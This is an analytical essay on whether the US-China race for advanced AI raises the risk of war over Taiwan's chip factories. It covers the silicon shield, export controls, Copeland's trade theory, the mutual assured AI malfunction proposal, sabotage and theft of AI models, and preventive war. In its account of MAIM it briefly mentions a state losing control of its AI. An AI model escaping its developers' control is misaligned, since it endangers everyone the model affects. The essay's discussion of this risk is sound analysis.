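If AI has raised Taiwan's value mainly for the United States, chips might draw America into a war that China started for other reasons. Goldstein (2026) worries about this in *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. Goldstein welcomes the ten plants that TSMC is building in the United States for about $250 billion, since they should make America less dependent on Taiwan, but fears that the investment will also give America a large economic interest in protecting Taiwan and "may come to seem like a large bribe". Goldstein argues that TSMC's factories in Taiwan cannot justify American intervention, because China has nuclear weapons and cares intensely about Taiwan, while the interests at stake are secondary for most Americans.

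McCallion similarly argues that America's need for Taiwan's chips does not easily justify a war, which would cost America far more than losing the chips and would probably stop the factories anyway.

Hsiao instead wants Washington to use the same dependence to make a business case for stability to both Americans and Beijing.

The obvious objection to Goldstein and McCallion is that an invasion would look less dangerous to Beijing if it knew that the United States would stay out. McCallion doubts that the United States can deter China once Beijing believes that only force can achieve unification, and would prefer that Washington reassure Beijing so that it never reaches that point. Reassurance might keep the peace, but only if Beijing is content to wait.

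### Would war set back Chinese AI?

Another argument is that a war would leave China further behind in AI. In peacetime China can buy some foreign chips and tools, import materials and train engineers while its own chipmakers improve. War would end most of that trade. If the fighting also destroyed Taiwan's fabs, the United States and its allies, which make most of the necessary equipment, could build replacements elsewhere, but China could not.

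How much China would lose by going to war depends on what it can get in peacetime, which American policy keeps changing. Before 2022, Chinese companies could buy leading AI chips like anyone else. The United States then refused almost all such sales until January 2026, when it began to consider some case by case, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The November rules have since removed most of China's remaining access to TSMC. Still, China has not done badly in peacetime, since its best models are only months behind.

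The argument also runs together two ways of falling behind. China could end up with less computing power than it would have had in peace, or further behind the United States, and a war might do the first without the second. Suppose America has 50 units of compute today and China has 10. These numbers are invented:

| | America | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 |
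| After two years of peace | 200 | 30 | 6.7 to 1 |
| After two years of war | 60 | 12 | 5 to 1 |

In this example, China loses more than half the compute it would have had without a war, which is terrible for a government that wants AI for economic growth. But a government that feared an American takeoff might care more that America had 60 units of compute instead of 200.

Such a gain would not last. The industry study that McCallion quotes estimated that replacing all of Taiwan's contract chipmaking would take at least three years and cost $350 billion. American companies could probably restore the small part used for AI sooner, if they also solved the packaging problem. China would meanwhile be poorer and under sanctions. War would therefore very likely set Chinese AI back over a decade. It could help China only in the first few years, so it would make sense as a way to win the AI race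 only if Chinese leaders expected those years to be decisive.

### Denial and timing

The hollow-prize argument does not apply to an attacker who only wants to stop the fabs, because the United States would lose their chips whether they were bombed or captured and unable to run. Hsiao's reasoning about the proposed ban does not apply to such an attacker either, because a China that no longer used TSMC would lose less by destroying it.

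McCallion's partial reply is that invasion is probably Beijing's last resort and that competition over technology does not have to turn into a war over territory. China would have to weigh any delay to American AI against losing a quarter or more of its GDP. A missile attack on the fabs alone would not advance unification and would probably make Taiwan more hostile. These are good reasons to doubt that China would attack only to deny America chips. They are less reassuring if China is already close to invading for political reasons, because it could then damage American AI with little additional loss.

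A political aim also leaves the date open. Xi is 73, so unification in his lifetime could mean any time in the next twenty years or so, and AI could affect which year he chose. McCallion replies that China has reason to wait while it still depends on foreign chip technology. But he also warns that an American military build-up around Taiwan could make Beijing see a "closing window" and attack before its prospects got worse. The same logic of preventive war should apply to AI, since Beijing might also attack early if it expected an American superintelligence.

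The difference is that Beijing can count ships and missiles, whereas a takeoff is still a forecast that many experts dispute.

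## The argument that shared dependence on Taiwan keeps the peace

Many people in Taiwan think the chip factories protect the island. They believe Beijing holds back because a war would cut off the supply of chips that China needs and that other countries would fight to keep. Cutting China off from the chips affects these two reasons for peace differently.

### Where the silicon shield came from

The journalist Craig Addison, a former editor of a Hong Kong trade magazine, made this argument in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, published in the International Herald Tribune in September 2000 (Addison, 2000). The article pointed out that Taiwan had become the world's third-largest maker of computer hardware and that IBM, Dell and Cisco relied on its factories. Addison argued that the United States had gone to war after Iraq invaded Kuwait mostly to protect the oil supply, and would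 very probably do the same for electronics. In a longer version for the Taipei Times in May 2001, Addison changed the assessment of American intervention from "highly probable" to "certain" (Addison, 2001).

Taiwanese companies then moved much of their laptop and phone production to China, and Addison changed the argument. In a 2009 documentary, he argued that China would not attack because an attack would harm China itself. Andy Grove of Intel called this "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction", according to the Taipei Times (2009). In *The Evolution of Taiwan's Silicon Shield*, Addison (2022) says that both versions still apply in their own way.

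Addison's main evidence for the American half was that President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups in 1996, after China fired missiles into the waters near Taiwan. But Clinton had other reasons to do that. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the shield a myth, because the United States has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945. (That date is a little early. President Truman was still ruling out intervention in January 1950, and sent the navy that June. It was still decades before TSMC existed.)

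The idea remains popular in Taipei. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories "non-operable" and cause economic turmoil on both sides (Taipei Times, 2022). In 2025 Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun rejected an American proposal to split chip production evenly between the two countries. Asia Times links the refusal to the Taiwanese belief that the world's reliance on their chips helps protect them. *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race*, by Foreign Minister Lin (2026), calls Taiwan an irreplaceable partner if America wants to keep its lead in AI, though without using the phrase "silicon shield". Lin appeals only to America's need for the chips and does not mention China's.

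### What changes when China loses access

China buys about a third of its semiconductors from Taiwan, and this seems to have influenced its behaviour at least once. *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022) notes that after Nancy Pelosi's visit, Beijing put sanctions on Taiwanese farm products but carefully avoided chips. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's “Silicon Shield”* also suggests that China's need for the chips limited its retaliation. This is decent evidence that Beijing avoids trade measures that would hurt its own industry, but weaker evidence about war, in which China would lose far more than the chips.

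Export controls weaken this restraint by leaving China with less to lose, and Beijing has been weakening it too. After China barred its big technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips in September 2025, the AI researcher Andrew Ng warned in *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* that China was becoming less vulnerable to a disruption in Taiwan while America was not. Some of the restraint remains, since China still imports many ordinary chips and assembles iPhones around TSMC's processors. But China has lost most of its access to AI chips, which matter most in an AI race.

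The expectation that America would defend its supply does not depend on what China can buy. If anything, it has grown stronger, because American companies need Taiwan much more than they did before the AI boom. But there are two reasons to doubt it. First, some Americans want to stay out regardless. Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* (2026) proposes replacing strategic ambiguity with an explicit policy of nonintervention. Second, the comparison with Kuwait no longer holds once a war starts. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells, and crews put the fires out within the year. Nobody could repair bombed chip factories that quickly. The United States therefore has a strong economic reason to deter a war over Taiwan, but a much weaker one to join after the factories have stopped.

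American dependence on Taiwan's chip factories would also make them worth destroying, so deterrence increasingly relies on the same dependence that gives China a motive to attack.

### Selling China chips so that it has something to lose

Some who accept this reasoning want to make China dependent on Taiwan again. To that end, Ben Thompson proposed in Stratechery in 2025 to let Chinese companies buy from Nvidia and TSMC, while closing the loopholes in the ban on chipmaking machines so that SMIC could not replace TSMC. He admitted that the sales would "unleash China in terms of AI". By March 2026 he was proposing to sell China chips a generation or two behind the best, according to TBPN Digest's *If AI is like nuclear weapons, private companies can't expect to control* (2026). Copeland had similarly recommended in 2022 that China be promised a continued supply of Taiwanese chips, but not the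 Dutch machines used to make them.

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, also think that dependence deters war, but they disagree about restricting chipmaking machines. They argue that broad controls on any part of the supply chain push China to build its own version, which leaves it with less to lose from a war. They would restrict only technology with direct military uses, and would give each control an expiry date and clear conditions for lifting it.

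Nvidia and TSMC would make the most money from Thompson's plan. As Thompson himself points out, Nvidia also wants to keep Chinese programmers using CUDA, the software that ties them to its chips, rather than a rival. The other side has commercial interests too. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Bloomberg that selling the H200 to China would be "a big mistake", as Stratechery reported, and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies.

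Selling chips to China could reduce the risk of war by giving China more to lose and by keeping it from falling as far behind. The earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers, can show each effect separately. In that example, China has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, and America's cost of war is 0.10.

| Effect of chip sales | China's cost of war | China's chance of winning after a takeoff | China's value from war now | Most America would concede after a takeoff | China's better choice |
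|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Fight |
| China has more to lose | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Fight |
| China falls less far behind | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Fight |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Wait |

The table overstates how much more China would have to lose, because losing access to chips could hardly double the cost of a war that might already take a quarter or more of China's GDP. If chips raised that cost only from 0.10 to 0.11, sales would have to lift China's chance after a takeoff to 0.29 before waiting became as good as fighting. So the plan would have to keep the peace mainly by letting China keep up in AI.

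Its opponents object to exactly that. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official quoted in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, says that selling chips 18 months behind the best would cancel America's biggest advantage. Thompson's compromise of selling older chips faces the same trade-off, because older chips reassure Beijing less.

McGuire also expects China to keep reducing its dependence even while it can buy American chips. Thompson answers that Huawei would choose TSMC over SMIC if it could, whatever its founder says. The evidence so far favours McGuire. Pham and Scholten report that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Tencent and ByteDance, which both now plan to put domestic chips first. The threat of losing chips is also a limited deterrent, because a war would stop new deliveries but the chips already delivered would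 keep running in Chinese data centres for years.

### Copeland's theory of trade and war

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that trade sometimes restrains a state and sometimes provokes it, depending on how much trade its leaders expect in the future. Current trade is a poor guide to those expectations. Trade makes a state richer and therefore stronger, but also vulnerable to an embargo. While its leaders expect the trade to continue, they have good reason to avoid a war that would end it. If they come to expect that others will cut it off, they foresee economic decline followed by military decline, and may decide to fight while they still can.

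In a simple model, the expected value of trade to a state is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the probability that trade continues, *B* is the benefit if it does, and *C* is the harm if others cut it off after the state has come to rely on it. If *B* is 10 and *C* is 30, the same volume of trade is worth 6 to a government that is 90% sure it will continue, and −2 to one that is 70% sure.

This is a problem for the plan to sell China chips, because sales today reassure Beijing only if it expects them to continue. American policy has given it little reason to expect that. Pham and Scholten list several reversals in 2025 and 2026, including the lifting of restrictions on chip design software in July 2025 and the easing of rules on the H200 six months later. The November 2026 rules then cut off most of China's access to TSMC. A president who wanted to promise Beijing a steady supply would face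 the commitment problem again.

### Japan in 1941 and China today

Copeland's main example is Japan, which grew from about 1880 to 1930 by trading with other great powers and came to depend on them for raw materials. In the 1930s Britain, France and the United States turned towards closed economic blocs, and Japan tried to secure its supplies by controlling its neighbours. That made Japan look more aggressive, which gave the others new grounds to restrict trade.

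After Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and Britain and the Dutch joined in. Japan lost almost 90% of its imported oil, according to *We Risk Backing China Into A Corner Over Taiwan* (Kreiter 2022). It had reserves for perhaps two years. Washington wanted Japan to withdraw from China before it would restore normal trade, and the Japanese army refused. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet away while it seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, a ChinaTalk interview about the history of sanctions, calls a state's feeling that its time is running out "temporal claustrophobia."

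The chip controls are similar in that a US-led coalition controls something a rising Asian power needs, and the restrictions have made that power want to be self-sufficient. Copeland warned in August 2022 that if Chinese officials suspected America might cut off Taiwanese chips, they might decide to take the island at once.

Two months later the United States cut off China's access to the most advanced AI chips, and four years on China has not invaded Taiwan. This counts against the simple version of the comparison, though less than it might seem, because China kept access to most other chips. Several differences also help explain why China has waited.

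Japan's armed forces would have come to a halt when their oil reserves ran out. Chips last for years, so China's existing data centres keep working under an embargo and fall behind only as rivals install newer chips.

China also has better substitutes than Japan did. Japan had very little oil of its own and failed to make enough synthetic fuel. Huawei's chips are worse than Nvidia's, but Ng notes that Huawei connects 384 of its chips into one system to compete with Nvidia's 72-chip system, and China can build the extra power plants this requires. Chinese chipmakers are also improving, so China has some reason to expect its position to get better, whereas Japan's got worse with each month of waiting. If China expected a fast takeoff, much of this difference would disappear, because its chipmakers might not catch up in time.

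China could not run captured fabs without foreign machines and parts, whereas Japan could pump the oil it captured. Japanese leaders also gambled in 1941, before anyone had nuclear weapons, that America would accept a settlement after some early defeats. A Chinese government making the same gamble would have to consider that nuclear war could destroy its cities. Copeland does not discuss this difference.

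The embargo also only partly explains Japan's decision. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and already wanted an empire in Asia, so the embargo probably affected when and whom Japan attacked more than whether it would expand. Something similar could be true of China and Taiwan.

### Wars between trading partners

The obvious objection is that trading partners do fight each other. Britain and Germany traded heavily until they went to war in 1914. Copeland has argued elsewhere that German leaders expected other empires to shut them out of markets and raw materials, which would fit the theory. But leaders often make gloomy remarks about the future, so a historian who looks for pessimism about trade before a war will usually find some. Fear of Russia's growing army explains Germany's choice at least as well.

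The Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the more useful case. Copeland's explanation is that the dependence was lopsided. The European Union got about 40% of its natural gas from Russia, and Russia could expect higher prices to make up for most of the sales it lost. Europe had also kept buying after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Vladimir Putin therefore had reason to think that Europe would not put up much resistance, and underestimated it badly. (Copeland adds that Putin feared losing this leverage if Ukraine developed its own large gas fields. That may have played a part, but Copeland accepts that worries about NATO and dreams of empire mattered more.)

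Pham and Scholten reply that Russia is a poor comparison for China. Russia sells oil and gas, which it could redirect to other buyers, while China depends on machines and software that only a few Western companies can supply. They are probably right that China would find sanctions harder to escape. The more serious problem for the silicon shield is that Russia was emboldened by its opponents' dependence, and in AI chips America is now the more dependent side. Beijing might conclude that Washington would give way in a crisis over Taiwan to keep the chips coming, but the shield only works if Beijing expects Washington to fight.

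Dependence can also give a country a reason to seize what it depends on. Pham and Scholten accept that if TSMC could make chips with only Taiwanese inputs, the factories would tempt China to invade. Like McCallion, they think TSMC's need for foreign suppliers removes that temptation, and they compare the suppliers to Roman soldiers who locked their shields together. For example, ASML's machines need German lasers and optics, and TSMC's customers design their chips with mostly American software.

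This does not help against an attacker who only wants to stop the factories. Neither does the "Broken Nest" proposal, under which Taiwan would wreck its own chip industry if China invaded. Chih-Yuan Lu, a Taiwanese chip executive whom Addison interviewed for the 2009 film, compared the industry to a piece of jade in the pocket of someone who cannot defend himself. He said robbers will come for it, and if two of them fight over it, one may break it at the last moment so that the other cannot have it.

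## The argument that China would sabotage AI projects or bargain instead

Short of starting a war over Taiwan, a government that feared a rival's takeoff could speed up its own AI work, steal the rival's models, offer a deal, pressure the rival's economy or sabotage its data centres. The best-known proposal for keeping the peace in an AI race, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), relies on the threat of sabotage. The risk to Taiwan depends largely on whether any of these responses could work in the few months that a fast takeoff might allow.

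### What China could do in a few months

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a paper on the geopolitical risks of a race to AGI, classifies the ways a state might respond if its rival seemed about to win. It focuses on preventive action, drawing on past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons. Its author thinks uncertainty about AGI could make preventive action especially tempting, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is still unclear.

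China's mildest response would be to speed up its own AI development. New fabs take years to build, so within months China could only make better use of the chips it had, for instance by pooling them in one national project. The United States had about five times China's high-end computing capacity in October 2025, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites. But the American total is split among several competing companies, so a pooled Chinese project might match one of them.

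Stealing could narrow the gap faster. Chinese companies already copy some abilities of American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This only works on models that outsiders can use, and in a takeoff the most important ones would probably stay inside the laboratory. China would then have to steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) says China could very likely do this if it wanted to. However, the laboratory would keep improving the original, so China would have to steal repeatedly during the takeoff. It would also have far fewer chips to run its copies on.

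*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) claims that China is already running a coordinated campaign of distillation, theft and sabotage. Mahmood writes for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group close to President Trump, and wants Congress to go on the offensive. Distillation by several companies is not in itself evidence of a coordinated campaign.

China could also apply pressure outside AI, through sanctions, limits on rare earth exports or a partial closure of Taiwan's ports. These measures would have to hurt the United States before the takeoff was over, and American companies would have stockpiles to use in the meantime. Sabotage would require access that China had prepared long before the crisis. A missile attack on American data centres would require weapons that could reach them and a government willing to attack a nuclear power.

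### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that any state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper says the great powers are already in this situation and that governments should try to make it more stable.

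*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning in reply to critics. A state with the only superintelligence might even find a way around nuclear deterrence, and its rivals could not trust a promise of restraint because of the commitment problem. Even if they did trust it, they would have a reason to act, because the state might lose control of its AI, endangering its allies as well as its enemies. Rivals would also have the means to act, because the most advanced AI needs very large data centres that are hard to hide or bury, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of chips is fragile.

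Under the proposal, a state would escalate in steps. It would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects and covertly interfering with them. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would show that the attacker was serious and give the other side a chance to back down.

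For this to be stable, the paper recommends that states discuss in advance what would provoke an attack. They should also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and let rivals inspect them. Finally, they should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Governments would therefore have to leave some of their most valuable property exposed on purpose.

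MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could always strike back. But under MAIM, states would attack first, before a rival finishes its AI. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says this inverts the logic that kept the Cold War from becoming a direct war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ, and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is closer but not very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

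### Whether sabotage would stop a takeoff

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, wrote an early critique of MAIM. In Mazarr's summary, neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible.

Cyberattacks can reach more targets, but their effects may not last. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers who notice interference with a training run can go back to the last good copy of the model. Attacks that damage hardware rarely reach all of it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Abecassis has also taken part in war games about AI races in which China and the United States regularly sabotaged each other,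 which slowed both countries down but didn't stop either.

A threat to delay an AI project may not deter a state from pursuing it. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well take the chance. Suppose a project costs 5 and success would be worth 100 (the numbers are invented). If sabotage can only destroy the project, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage succeeds more than 95% of the time. If successful sabotage also came with wider attacks that did another 20 in damage, the threshold would fall to about 79%. MIRI similarly argues that to deter a determined state, the saboteur would probably have to threaten punishment well beyond the AI project, which is much more likely to lead to war.

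Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it does not deter, because it slows the rival, forces it to spend money on defence, and reveals its intentions if it carries on anyway. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, and China might need only a little, since American models lead by months. But the United States would probably sabotage Chinese projects in return, and if both countries slowed down equally, the gap would remain.

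China would also have to be willing to attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same policy as evidence that a vague threat can deter, because nobody has taken down the American power grid even though the United States never specified exactly what would make it retaliate. If they are right, the policy should also help protect American data centres, which makes Chinese sabotage less likely.

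### The difficulty of observing a rival's progress

A state that wants to stop a takeoff has to know when one is coming. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that this is harder than MAIM's authors admit. (Hendrycks edits the magazine, so it published this critique of its own editor's proposal.)

Arnold sees four problems with relying on spies to monitor a rival's AI projects. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much and are much harder to see. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model developed for far less money than leading American models. Progress might also come too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and the work might be spread over many laboratories and sites. Finally, spying can make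 things worse, because access that lets a state watch a project also lets it steal from it.

A state risks missing a real takeoff or attacking because of a false alarm. The second mistake could easily happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year that an American laboratory is on the verge of a takeoff. Suppose also that Chinese intelligence would notice a real one 80% of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 20% of the years without one. After an alarm, the chance that the takeoff is real would be 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%.

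In the main version of the earlier worked example, war made sense for China only if a takeoff was more than 50% likely, so China would hold back. But sabotage would do China less harm than war, so it would make sense at a lower probability. A government prepared to sabotage at 25% would act on this alarm, and would be wrong about 69% of the time. This supports the warning by Rehman and colleagues that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

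Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. They also say that in most projections, fully automated AI research would take months to years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to notice and respond. China also has less trouble seeing into rival laboratories than the United States does. AI Frontiers describes American laboratories as easier to spy on than Chinese ones, which work closely with a government that can watch its citizens much more freely. But China could know what a laboratory has built without knowing what it will lead to, and many influential people in China doubt that current methods can produce superintelligence at all.

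Even with good intelligence, China would have to decide how much AI progress would justify sabotage. Hendrycks's main example of a red line, a threshold that would provoke sabotage, is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. MIRI objects that this comes very late and that laboratories approach it gradually, so there may never be a day when an attack seems justified. Events since then fit the objection fairly well. AI has gradually taken over much of the work at the leading American laboratories, and China has not openly attacked an American data centre in response. Hendrycks and Khoja say red lines need not be exact if governments keep talking about them, and that early, limited sabotage can show where they are. But sabotage can do this only if the victim recognises it as a warning, which won't happen if the damage looks like an accident.

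### Delaney's estimate

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tries to quantify the argument. It reduces the argument to three claims and assumes that the United States is ahead.

| Claim | Probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only America develops superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
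| If so, Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China fears escalation, or expects to catch up |
| If so, America backs down to avoid a world war | 60% | American hawks prevail, or AI work moves to protected sites |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. But the second claim already includes a six-month delay, so on these numbers the chance of such a delay is 42%. The remaining 17% is the chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That outcome is the most likely to lead to a major war, and it is not much less probable than the one in which MAIM works.

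The figures are one researcher's guesses, and they leave out one way the threat of sabotage could succeed. Washington might never race openly if it expected sabotage and did not want to fight over it. Still, the figures suggest that someone can take the argument seriously and expect it to fail more often than not.

### Bargaining

A deal would spare both countries these risks. RAND has modelled the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. The result depends on how much each side expects to gain from being first and how dangerous it thinks the technology is. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that they could create the conditions for cooperation.

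For example, suppose a country values getting ahead at 10 and avoiding a disaster that would hit everyone at 300. If racing would raise the chance of disaster by more than about 3.3 percentage points, the country should hold back, even without a promise from the other side. If its leaders think racing adds less risk than that, or that only the other side's AI is dangerous, they have an incentive to race.

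RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which describes a 2025 exercise, suggests that the expected gain matters a great deal. Participants considered what the United States should do if China might reach AGI first. How seriously they took risky responses depended on how large and lasting they thought a first-mover advantage would be. The exercise was about American choices, so it is only indirect evidence about Beijing.

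MAIM's supporters see sabotage as a way to reach a deal. They argue that states have little reason to accept inspections today, and that the threat of sabotage would give them one. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Delaney adds that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make an agreement easier for Washington to accept.

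MIRI argues that this reasoning is circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish a project it cannot detect, and it needs inspections to detect one. To get inspections, it might have to threaten something other than the hidden project.

Others doubt that China would keep its word. NIPP (2026), an American think tank on defence policy, says China has consistently enjoyed the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. It expects rules on AI, especially those that China proposes, to disadvantage the United States. This is a good reason not to rely on promises, but a weaker reason to reject an agreement with inspections. Lack of time may be the greater obstacle. The first American-Soviet talks on limiting nuclear weapons took two and a half years, from 1969 to 1972, even though satellites could already count missile silos. If a takeoff lasted months, governments would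 have to agree on most of the inspections before it began.

### What follows for Taiwan's factories

Taiwan's fabs are in several ways easier to attack than American data centres. TSMC's most advanced factories stand at a few sites within range of many Chinese missiles, while the data centres are spread across a continent on the far side of the Pacific. Hendrycks and Khoja list the chip supply chain among the weak points of AI development, and think a powerful state could block it for months or years.

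MIRI would prefer earlier red lines, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, because outsiders can see these more easily than progress in algorithms. Abecassis has in mind a system that prevents advanced AI everywhere, and does not propose attacking Taiwan. But if Beijing acted on the same reasoning alone, TSMC's factories would be an obvious target.

Taiwan's chip factories fit MAIM's conditions badly, however. They are near large cities and make far more than AI chips, so an attack would kill civilians and damage much of the world economy, including China's. Beijing couldn't offer to restore a bombed factory, so a temporary closure of Taiwan's ports would work better as coercion. It could offer to lift the closure in return for inspections or a slowdown.

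The escalating sabotage would also begin only when China saw a takeoff coming. Attacking the fabs that late would have a limited effect, because the United States would keep the chips it already had. If computing capacity would otherwise have kept doubling every nine months, six months without any new chips would leave the United States with about 63% of the capacity it would have had. That would slow a takeoff but probably not stop it.

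Failed sabotage could still lead China to attack Taiwan's factories. If cyberattacks did not work, China would have to choose between giving up, attacking the American mainland and attacking something else. The factories might then look like the least dangerous target, even if hitting them achieved less.

Successful sabotage could also give China a new reason to stop Taiwan's fabs. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could rebuild destroyed data centres. It would need new chips to do that, and most of them would come from Taiwan.

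Better protection for American data centres might also move the danger to Taiwan. Mazarr wants to disperse and harden them as part of a strategy of mutual restraint, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making American AI more resilient. This should make sabotage less tempting, but if the chips still came from Taiwan, its factories would become the weakest part of the system.

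Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if a war over Taiwan had already broken out. China might then attack data centres it would have left alone in peacetime, even if the war had begun over unification rather than AI.

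## The argument that preventive war is unlikely and restraint can keep it so

Some researchers doubt that either China or the United States would go to war to stop the other's AI. They also think governments can lower the risk further by promising restraint and making their countries harder to hurt. Much of this work comes from RAND, whose main study of the problem is *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. A working version, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), appeared in May 2025. Both versions assume that AI keeps advancing rapidly towards AGI, ask how that would affect relations between states, and conclude that war is improbable in absolute terms.

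### What raises or lowers the pressure to attack

The study names four things that determine how tempting a preventive attack would be. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes them at length in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

The temptation to start a preventive war depends partly on the shift in power that leaders expect. It is greatest if they think AGI will quickly bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, and that the first country to develop it will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up.

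Leaders would also consider whether an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival is inevitable. Burdette and Demelash count extreme demands from a stronger rival as conflict, even if no war follows. A government that expected a rival with superintelligence to leave it alone would have little reason to attack.

All four conditions have to point towards war, which helps explain why Rendall and colleagues think war is improbable. A huge expected shift in power creates little pressure to attack if no attack could prevent it, and an easy target is not worth hitting if the rival seems harmless. Rendall and colleagues add that it is hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity", and training an AI model looks like ordinary business from the outside.

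Taiwan's factories are a partial exception. Compared with bombing American data centres, attacking them scores better on cost and worse on effectiveness.

The low probability of preventive war also depends on what leaders believe, and beliefs can change quickly. Clark points out that people who succeed in warning governments about powerful AI may make an attack more likely. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI could make the rivalry more stable by making the situation clearer. That clarity would help if AGI turned out to be less decisive than governments feared, but it would make things worse if their fears were confirmed.

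### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Since American companies lead, the United States is more likely to hold such a monopoly. Part of the risk is therefore that a successful American project might tempt an American president to attack China's AI projects before they caught up. At least one analyst has already suggested in print that Washington should consider preventive strikes on Chinese data centres.

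The four conditions suggest that a monopolist might be more tempted to attack than a government trying to prevent a monopoly. The monopolist would know that AGI was real, while the other government would be acting on a forecast. The monopolist's AI might also improve its weapons, cyberattacks and defences, which would make an attack cheaper and more effective.

The earlier worked example, again with invented numbers, shows how much reducing the damage from war matters. Suppose America has AGI and a 0.9 chance of winning a war, which would fall to 0.5 if China caught up. War does 0.1 of damage to each side, and an attack would be certain to keep China behind. An attack is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to America. Peace is worth up to 1.0 if China stays behind, but only 0.6 if it catches up. America should therefore attack only if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to catch up, the same threshold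 China faced in the main version of the example. If AGI cut the damage to America to 0.02, an attack would be worth 0.88 and the threshold would fall to 30%. With a lead of only months, an American government might well think the chance was above 30%.

The closest precedent, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, is reassuring. Some American officials and generals wanted to use it before the Soviet Union built its own weapons, but President Truman rejected preventive war. He also had less time than he thought. Weeks before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. A monopolist may fail to attack because it overestimates its lead, but this is not a reliable safeguard.

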